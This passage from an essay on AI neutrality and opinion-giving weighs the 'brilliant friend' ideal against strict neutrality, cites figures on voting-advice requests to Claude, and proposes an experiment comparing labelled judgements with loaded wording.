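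Askell and colleagues describe a different ideal for advice, a brilliant friend with professional knowledge who speaks frankly and will "offer their personal opinion where relevant". Such a friend would probably tell the city employee what they thought. But a friend also knows the person's finances, temperament and history, while a chatbot may have only two sentences of context. In the break-up example, lack of information is a better reason than neutrality for withholding an opinion. That reason weakens as the user supplies more detail, whereas a strict neutrality rule would apply however much the model knew.

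The scale argument applies especially directly to voting. Anthropic found requests about whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations, or roughly one in 50 of those about elections. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. Declining to recommend a candidate therefore probably disappoints few users, but these figures don't measure how many want moral advice about their own lives.

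### What evidence about readers could settle

Some of these disagreements are about how people respond to wording, and experiments could resolve them. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on how people respond.

| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Does plain wording make readers underestimate how serious an event was? | Fact about readers |
| Does a labelled judgement influence readers less than a loaded word? | Fact about readers |
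| Do people on opposing sides trust neutral answers more? | Fact about readers |
| May a model try to change moral opinions if it is open about doing so? | Values |
| How widely must people agree before a model treats a moral question as closed? | Values |
| Should residents, governments or common usage decide a territory's name? | Values |

As described earlier, when researchers told models to be neutral, Americans saw less slant in the answers and were more satisfied with them. This supports the argument from trust, although being satisfied with one answer isn't the same as trusting a source for years.

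In the headline experiments, the word "believe" made claims look like opinion, which suggests that labels can work. A phrase such as "in my view" may likewise help readers recognise a judgement that could pass for fact if left unattributed. The same effect makes labels risky for well-established facts, which readers could mistake for opinion.

The experiments on thick terms show that disclaimers have limits. If saying "I mean this neutrally" doesn't neutralise "cruel" for most people, a disclaimer at the top of an answer would probably do little to neutralise the loaded words below it. So the model would still have to state the facts in plain words.

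None of these experiments compared reports of the same event with a labelled judgement, a judgement hidden in the wording, and no judgement. The park reports could be used to do this. One group would read the plain report, a second a version with "tore down" and "managed to offer only", and a third the plain report followed by a labelled criticism of the city. Everyone would then rate the city's conduct, recall as many facts as they could, and mark any sentence they thought expressed an opinion. A fourth group could read the plain report followed by a labelled defence of the city, to test whether labels work equally well for criticism and defence.

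If the labelled criticism changed opinions much less than the loaded wording did, labelling would protect readers as well as inform them. If it changed opinions just as much, labelling would still be more honest, but it would also raise the worry about one model pushing thousands of people the same way. People who accept open persuasion might then be content with labels, but those who think a model should not influence moral opinions at all would still want the judgement left out.
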